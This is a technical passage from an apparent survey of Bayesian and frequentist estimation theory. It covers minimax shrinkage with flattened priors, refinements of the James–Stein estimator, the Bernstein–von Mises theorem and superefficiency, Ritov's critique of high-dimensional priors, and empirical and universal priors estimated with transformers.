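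Flattening means replacing λ by λ/a in Strawderman's prior, with a at least 1. If D is the largest squared distance between two targets, Bhagwat and colleagues prove that the combined estimator is minimax when

a ≥ (D/t*)(1 + 1/ρ)².

Here t* is the squared distance from a target at which the unflattened marginal may stop being superharmonic, and ρ is a number below 1 whose upper limit depends on the tail of the prior. The resulting estimator is admissible and minimax. The construction works for five or more means with Strawderman's priors, and for six or more with multivariate Student priors that have a whole number of degrees of freedom.

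Choosing a large enough to guarantee minimaxity can remove most of the benefit of shrinkage. For ten means, two targets with D = 500 and α = 0.9, the condition requires a to be about 160. When an observation is at a squared distance of 10 from one target, which is typical if that target is correct, the unflattened single-target prior moves the estimate 69% of the way to the target, but the flattened one moves it only about 0.5%. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so smaller values of a could also give minimax estimators.

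In their simulations, Bhagwat and colleagues used values of a from 1 to 12, which are too small for the theorem to apply at the target distances they chose. A combined estimator in these simulations reduced risk nearly as much at each target as the best single-target estimator did. The theorem settles a long-standing question about existence, but the support for using the method with distant targets currently comes more from the simulations than from the theorem.

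### Improving on James–Stein

The James–Stein estimator is inadmissible. When |x|² is less than d − 2, its shrinkage factor is negative, so it reverses the sign of every component. With ten means all equal to zero, this happens in 37% of datasets. Replacing negative factors with zero gives the positive-part estimator, which dominates the original and lowers the risk in the ten-mean example from 2 to about 1.26. The positive-part estimator is also inadmissible. Every admissible estimator in this problem is generalised Bayes and therefore smooth, but the positive-part estimator has a kink where the factor reaches zero.

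The harmonic prior gives an estimator that is admissible and dominates James–Stein, as Tatsuya Kubokawa proved in 1991. Its formula contains an integral, so recent work has looked for simpler alternatives. Kubokawa's general condition for dominating James–Stein required the amount of shrinkage to approach the James–Stein amount very quickly as |x| grows, which excluded many simple formulas.

Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, found a condition that allows a slower approach. They write the difference between the two risks as an average over |X|² and require a certain ratio in it never to decrease. Larger values of θ make large values of |X|² more probable, so if the new estimator is at least as good at θ = 0, it is at least as good everywhere. One calculation at the origin then replaces a comparison at every θ. Their examples include

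(1 − (d − 2)/(|X|² + 1))X,

which dominates James–Stein for every d ≥ 3. It belongs to the family that Stein used in 1956, before the James–Stein formula existed.

This estimator can still reverse signs when d is greater than 3. Maruyama and Takemura (2026), in *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage*, avoid the problem with the estimator

X/(1 + u + u² + … + uᵐ), where u = (d − 2)/|X|².

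With infinitely many terms, the sum would give the positive-part estimator. Stopping at a finite m keeps the factor positive and smooth. The estimator dominates James–Stein whenever m is at least 0.95√(d − 2). The proof uses analysis for high dimensions and numerical calculation for the rest. For ten means, m = 3 is enough.

| Squared length of x (ten means) | James–Stein factor | Positive-part factor | Factor with 1 added to the squared length | Factor with m = 3 |
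|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The factors differ mainly when x is close to the target. Maruyama and Takemura have in mind denoising methods that shrink whole blocks of coefficients at once. These methods can remove part of the signal when they set an entire block to zero, which the smooth factor never does. Their theorem compares the new estimator with James–Stein and does not show that it dominates the positive-part version.

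## Large samples and many parameters

As data accumulate while the number of parameters stays the same, the prior matters less and less, and most Bayes estimators become almost equal to the standard frequentist estimator. If the number of parameters grows with the data, the prior can matter however large the sample is.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent observations from the density f(x | θ), and let θ₀ be the true value. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. The Fisher information,

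I(θ) = E_θ[(∂ log f(X | θ)/∂θ)²],

measures how sensitive the distribution of one observation is to θ. It equals 1 for a normal mean with variance 1, and 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for a success probability.

By the theorem, the posterior is approximately normal for large n, with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI(θ₀)). More exactly, the total variation distance between the posterior and this normal distribution (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) tends to zero in probability. With several parameters, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix replaces 1/I(θ₀).

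*Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (Requadt, Li and Munk, 2025) sets out the usual conditions. The model must be smooth at θ₀, with positive Fisher information, and θ₀ must not lie on the edge of the parameter range. The prior density must be continuous and positive near θ₀. For any fixed distance, there must also be tests that separate θ₀ from all values farther away, with error probabilities that tend to zero. This last condition fails if, for example, θ and −θ always give the same distribution of data, since no test can then distinguish them.

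The posterior's normal shape comes from the likelihood. The log-likelihood has zero slope at its maximum θ̂, so near θ̂ it is approximately a constant minus ½nI(θ₀)(θ − θ̂)². The likelihood is therefore approximately a normal curve there, with a width of order 1/√n. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that a continuous prior is nearly constant over so short a range, so it nearly cancels when we normalize the posterior. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* completes the proof by bounding the rest of the posterior. A wider normal curve bounds it at moderate distances from θ̂, and the likelihood is exponentially small beyond any fixed distance.

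Suppose that 70% of trials succeed, but the prior for the success probability is a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 30, which has mean 0.25. After 10 trials the posterior mean is 0.34, about 2.5 standard errors below the observed proportion. The gap is 1.2 standard errors after 1,000 trials and 0.12 after 100,000. If the prior gave no probability to values near 0.7, the posterior would give them none either, however many trials were run.

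The theorem also implies that a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of large samples, provided the model is correct. If a model for normal data assumes variance 1 when the true variance is 4, the posterior mean is still close to the sample average, but the 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67% of the time.

### Efficiency, and why the bound is local

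If the prior also has a finite mean, the difference between the posterior mean and θ̂ becomes negligible compared with 1/√n. The posterior mean is therefore approximately normal, like θ̂, with mean θ₀ and variance 1/(nI(θ₀)). Statisticians call such an estimator asymptotically efficient. The posterior median is efficient too, because the median of a normal distribution is its mean. Requadt and colleagues cite a 1970 result by Chao that covers every loss equal to a power of the absolute error.

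The prior has to stay fixed as the sample grows. The minimax estimator of a proportion uses a beta prior that concentrates around ½ as n increases, so its bias, (½ − θ)/(1 + √n), shrinks no faster than the standard error. At θ = 0.1, its mean squared error in large samples is about 2.8 times that of the observed proportion.

An estimator is superefficient at θ₀ if its large-sample variance there is below 1/(nI(θ₀)). Joseph Hodges found an example for the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1. His estimator equals the sample average unless the average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it equals 0. At any fixed θ other than 0, it eventually agrees with the sample average as n grows. At θ = 0, it almost always equals the true value when n is large, so it is superefficient there.

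The estimator can do much worse than the average when θ is close to 0 but not equal to it. With 10,000 observations the cut-off is 0.1. If θ is 0.05, the estimator almost always reports 0, and its squared error is 0.0025, or 25 times the risk of the average. With 100 million observations and θ = 0.005, the ratio is 2,500. Lucien Le Cam and Bahadur showed that the points of superefficiency always have total length zero, but *The Role of Hajek's Convolution Theorem in Statistical Theory* warns that this sounds innocuous but is not.

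The local asymptotic minimax theorem deals with the problem by taking the worst case over a small neighbourhood of θ₀. For any sequence of estimators Tₙ,

lim_{c→∞} lim inf_{n→∞} sup_{|θ−θ₀| ≤ c/√n} n E_θ[(Tₙ − θ)²] ≥ 1/I(θ₀).

The left-hand side is infinite for Hodges's estimator at θ₀ = 0. *Local Asymptotics and Optimality* derives bounds of this kind by showing that, at the scale 1/√n, a smooth problem behaves like estimating a normal mean from one observation, where the minimax risk is the variance. The statistician Pfanzagl notes that many scholars regard the local theorem as an adequate expression of optimality.

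Bayes estimators that satisfy the Bernstein–von Mises conditions attain the bound, at least if we cap the squared error at a large multiple of 1/n so that rare, very large errors do not dominate the average. The James–Stein estimator is also superefficient at its target, though it never raises the total risk. Its advantage disappears towards the edge of the neighbourhood as c grows, so it does not violate the bound.

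### What the loss changes

In a large sample nearly all the posterior probability lies close to θ̂, so only the shape of the loss near zero error matters. Requadt and colleagues prove this for losses that lie between two multiples of |a − θ|ᵖ near the truth and do not grow too fast elsewhere. Most earlier theorems required the loss to depend only on the difference between a and θ, but this result does not. If the loss is approximately quadratic for small errors, the Bayes estimator is efficient.

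One example is estimating the rate θ of an exponential distribution, with a gamma prior whose parameters are both 2. The posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters A = n + 2 and B = 2 + ΣXᵢ. Squared error gives the estimate A/B. Kullback–Leibler loss and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance both give (A − 1)/B. The latter is the smallest mean squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The two estimates differ by 0.29 posterior standard deviations after 10 observations and by 0.03 after 1,000.

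Total variation distance, used as a loss, behaves like absolute error when the error is small. For a normal mean, this loss still gives an efficient estimator because the limiting loss is symmetric.

An asymmetric loss with a kink at zero shifts the Bayes estimate away from θ̂ by a roughly constant number of standard errors, however large the sample is. If underestimates are penalized three times as heavily as overestimates, as in the earlier example, the estimate is about 0.674 standard errors above θ̂, and its mean squared error is about 45% higher than that of θ̂. This is not a defect for someone whose losses have that asymmetry. The shift under LINEX loss shrinks like 1/n, faster than the standard error, and soon becomes negligible.

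### When the parameters multiply

The model determines how fast the number of parameters, p, can grow with the sample size, n, before the normal approximation fails. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) states that p must grow more slowly than √n for a class of models that includes logistic regression. For current status data, which record only whether an event has happened by the time of inspection, the best available result requires p to grow more slowly than the cube root of n. With a million observations, √n is 1,000 and the cube root is 100.

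Many modern problems have more parameters (p) than observations (n), so theorems about them need further assumptions. Li and Lu (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models*, assume that most coefficients are zero and use a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero. The posterior then concentrates on the correct set of nonzero coefficients and approaches the normal distribution it would have had if that set had been known in advance. In logistic regression, this holds if the square of each nonzero coefficient exceeds a multiple of log(p)/n. Ritov points out that many coefficients far below any such level can together explain the whole outcome. For example, the squares of 100,000 coefficients of about 0.003 add up to nearly 1.

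Ritov's main objection concerns priors that are meant to express beliefs. For example, one person might believe that the components of a million-dimensional parameter are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while another puts the mean at 0.002. Nobody could defend one of these opinions against the other. But the average of p such draws has a standard deviation of 1/√p, so with enough parameters the distributions of the average under the two priors hardly overlap. Ritov mentions 250,000 parameters, the number of pixels in a modest picture, but at that size the two means are only one standard deviation of the average apart. With 25 million parameters they are ten standard deviations apart, and the average is almost certain to fall below 0.001 under the first prior and above it under the second.

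This weakens a general guarantee for Bayesian methods. If some estimator is reliably close to the truth at every θ, then the posterior from any prior concentrates near the truth for almost all θ drawn from that prior. This holds because, given the data, a draw θ′ from the posterior has the same distribution as θ. An estimator that is usually close to θ is therefore usually close to θ′, so θ and θ′ are usually close to each other. With a few parameters and a positive, continuous prior, "almost all" leaves out little of interest, but with millions of parameters it can leave out nearly all the values that are typical under a very similar prior.

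A prior can also rule out patterns that the person who chose it never considered. Suppose a million parameters are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The difference between the averages of the first and second halves then has a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a difference of 0.01 is practically impossible under the prior. Few people who chose this prior because they knew nothing about the order of the parameters would say that such a difference is practically impossible.

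### Many small effects and their sum

Ritov's white-noise example shows how much damage such a hidden assumption can do. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, an observation Xᵢ is normal with mean μᵢ and variance 1/n. Each effect μᵢ lies between −i^(−ν) and i^(−ν), and the target is the weighted sum

ϑ = Σ i^(−ξ) μᵢ,

where ξ < ½ and ν + ξ > 1. Take ν = 1 and ξ = ¼, so the effects are at most 1/i in size and the weights fall slowly.

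A frequentist can sum the weighted observations up to i = n and ignore the rest. The variance of this sum is about 2/√n, and the squared bias from the ignored terms is at most about 16/√n.

A Bayesian who knows of no relation between the effects may treat them as independent and symmetric about zero. The arithmetic is simpler if normal priors with standard deviation 1/i replace Ritov's bounded priors. The posterior mean of μᵢ is then Xᵢ multiplied by n/(n + i²). With n = 10,000, the observation for i = 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the effect is at most 0.001. The Bayesian estimates the effect as almost zero, which is more accurate than using the observation.

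Adding up these estimates causes the trouble. The table gives the root mean squared error for ϑ when n = 10,000 and the ith effect has size exactly 1/i.

| Signs of the effects | Sum of the Bayes estimates | Weighted sum of the first n observations |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| All positive | 1.30 | 0.42 |

If the signs are random, the effects that the Bayesian sets close to zero mostly cancel, and the Bayes estimate is three times as accurate as the frequentist one. If the effects are all positive, ϑ is 4.60 and the Bayes estimate averages only 3.30. The posterior standard deviation is 0.046, so the error is about 28 times what the Bayesian expects. With more data, the Bayes estimate falls further behind, because its squared error shrinks like n^(−1/4), while that of the frequentist estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2).

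The additivity of posterior means helped with the project budget, but it is a drawback here because the Bayesian cannot shrink the effects for one purpose and leave them alone for another. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) argues that in the white-noise model, any method that gives additive estimates must do badly on at least one weighted sum for some true parameter values. Changing the prior therefore moves the failure to a different sum or to different parameter values.

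A survey example in *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* has a similar structure. In a population of billions, person j would answer yes with probability θⱼ and, if sampled, responds with known probability ξⱼ. The goal is to estimate the average of all the θⱼ. The likelihood contains the response probabilities only as constant factors, so someone whose prior treats θⱼ and ξⱼ as unrelated has no reason to use the ξⱼ. Ritov argues that their estimate will end up close to the plain average of the answers received.

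Suppose that half the population answers yes with probability 0.8 and responds with probability 0.9, while for the other half these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The true average is 0.5, but the answers received average 0.74. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each answer by that person's response probability before averaging over everyone sampled. It is unbiased, and with 10,000 people sampled its standard deviation is about 0.011.

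### Priors for a target and hierarchical priors

A Bayesian can reply by designing the prior for the quantity of interest. In the white-noise example, the Bayesian could use a prior in which the effects between i = 100 and i = 10,000 are proportional to their weights, with one unknown multiplier. The observations in that range then affect the posterior only through their weighted sum, which is what the frequentist uses. This answers the complaint about accuracy for that sum, but the Bayesian can no longer claim that the prior is a belief, because the range depends on n and a question about a different sum would need a different prior.

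For the survey, the corresponding change is to use a prior under which θⱼ may depend on ξⱼ. Here the reply seems stronger than Ritov allows, because people who rarely respond often differ from those who respond readily, and someone who knows this should build it into the prior. Ritov answers that even a small correlation, which a careful person thinks negligible, can bias the estimate.

A single prior can also work well for estimating one quantity under many possible true models. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate n^(−3/2) for frequency estimation* (2026) estimates a frequency in the presence of an unknown function. One prior gives an efficient posterior median for any smoothness of the function above a stated minimum. The prior therefore does not have to match the function's true smoothness, though the result concerns only the frequency.

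Another reply is to use a hierarchical prior, which puts a prior on the features that the parameters share. The Bayesian could suppose that i × μᵢ varies around an unknown common mean η. The first hundred or so effects are large enough to measure well, and if they are all positive, the posterior for η moves close to 1 and raises the estimates of the later effects too. This removes most of the bias in the table's second row, and a Bayesian could sincerely hold such a prior. But a hierarchical prior protects only against patterns that its author thought of. If the large effects had mixed signs and only the small ones were all positive, the posterior for η would stay near zero and the error would return.

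*Bayes procedures for adaptive inference in inverse problems* (2012) found a related limit in a white-noise problem. When a method learns the unknown function's smoothness from the data, it estimates the whole function at the best possible rate but may be suboptimal for a weighted sum of the function's coefficients. Lowering the estimated smoothness by ½ seems to help only when the true function is sufficiently regular.

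### Learning the prior from the data

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior itself. They suit problems with many similar parameters, each with its own observation, and the James–Stein estimator is an example. Herbert Robbins developed the general approach in the 1950s. Suppose that driver i has Xᵢ accidents in a year, where Xᵢ has a Poisson distribution with mean θᵢ, and the θᵢ are independent draws from an unknown prior G. If f_G(x) is the probability that a driver has x accidents, the posterior mean is

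E[θ | x] = (x + 1) f_G(x + 1)/f_G(x).

The right side involves G only through the distribution of accidents, which we can estimate by counting drivers. If 600 drivers had no accidents, 240 had one and 100 had two, the estimate is 240/600 = 0.4 for a driver with none and 2 × 100/240 = 0.83 for a driver with one. The ratios are unstable where counts are small; for example, if nobody had six accidents, the estimate for a driver with five would be zero. A more stable method is to compute the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate (NPMLE) of G, which is the prior that makes the observed counts most probable, and then apply Bayes' theorem.

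Empirical Bayes resolves the part of Ritov's objection that concerns nearly identical priors, because nobody has to choose between a mean of 0 and a mean of 0.002 in advance. This holds for the average error over many parameters whose order has no meaning, but not for a weighted sum like ϑ. The estimated prior also doesn't represent what anyone believed before seeing the data, and in some problems the data cannot identify it. Ritov notes that if each person gives a single yes-or-no answer, the answers can be used to estimate the average of the θᵢ but not their spread.

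### Universal priors

In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) show that a fixed hierarchical prior can replace empirical Bayes. They study the Poisson problem with every θᵢ between 0 and a known limit A. Their prior generates a random G by choosing k points uniformly between 0 and A and giving them random weights. The θᵢ are then independent draws from G. They measure performance by regret, the extra mean squared error compared with the Bayes estimator that uses the true G.

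If k is a large enough multiple of log n/log log n, the regret of the Bayes estimator is at most

C log³n / (n (log log n)²)

for every true G on the interval, where C depends only on A and the chosen multiple. The smallest possible worst-case regret is of order (log n/log log n)²/n, so the bound is too large by at most a factor of order log n. The estimator is also admissible, while the one based on the NPMLE is inadmissible when A is a whole number of at least 3.

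The proof requires the prior to put enough probability near every possible G, where two choices of G are close if they give the counts similar distributions. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates near the true G, and the estimate of each θᵢ approaches the estimate one would use if G were known. This is possible because G is the distribution of a single number, and a distribution on a few points can approximate its effect on the counts.

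The theorem covers every G in the class, so it is a strong answer to the claim that good performance under one prior implies little about performance under other truths. It does not answer the objection about belief, because Cannella and colleagues chose the prior for its performance, and k increases with the sample size, which Ritov regards as illegitimate for a prior that expresses an opinion. The theorem also concerns average squared error and does not cover the white-noise sum.

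This posterior mean is difficult to compute exactly, so Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer, a kind of neural network, on simulated datasets, as with the neural Bayes estimators described earlier. They used A = 50, k = 10 and 512 observations per dataset. On test data from two other families of priors, averaged over 4,096 runs, the network had lower regret than the NPMLE method at the same sample size. Two networks from earlier work, trained on other priors, also had lower regret than the NPMLE method. Cannella and colleagues do not claim that their simple prior is the best in practice.

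The theorem describes the exact Bayes estimator, so its relevance depends on how closely the network approximates that estimator. The researchers checked this by training networks on priors that allowed only 2, 5 or 10 possible choices of G, for which they could compute the exact Bayes estimate. The networks' outputs differed from it by much less than the exact estimator's regret. For finite training sets, the researchers prove the same bound only when the number of simulated datasets grows faster than any power of n.

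A trained network also accepts datasets longer than those it trained on. As the test data grew beyond 512 observations, its regret kept falling at first but could then level off. Cannella and colleagues explain this with a model in which the network raises the likelihood to the power n/m, where n is the training length and m the test length. The posterior then narrows only as much as it would with n observations, and their regret bound stays near 1/n instead of falling to 1/m. In the tests with two possible choices of G, the power that best matched the network's output was close to n/m.
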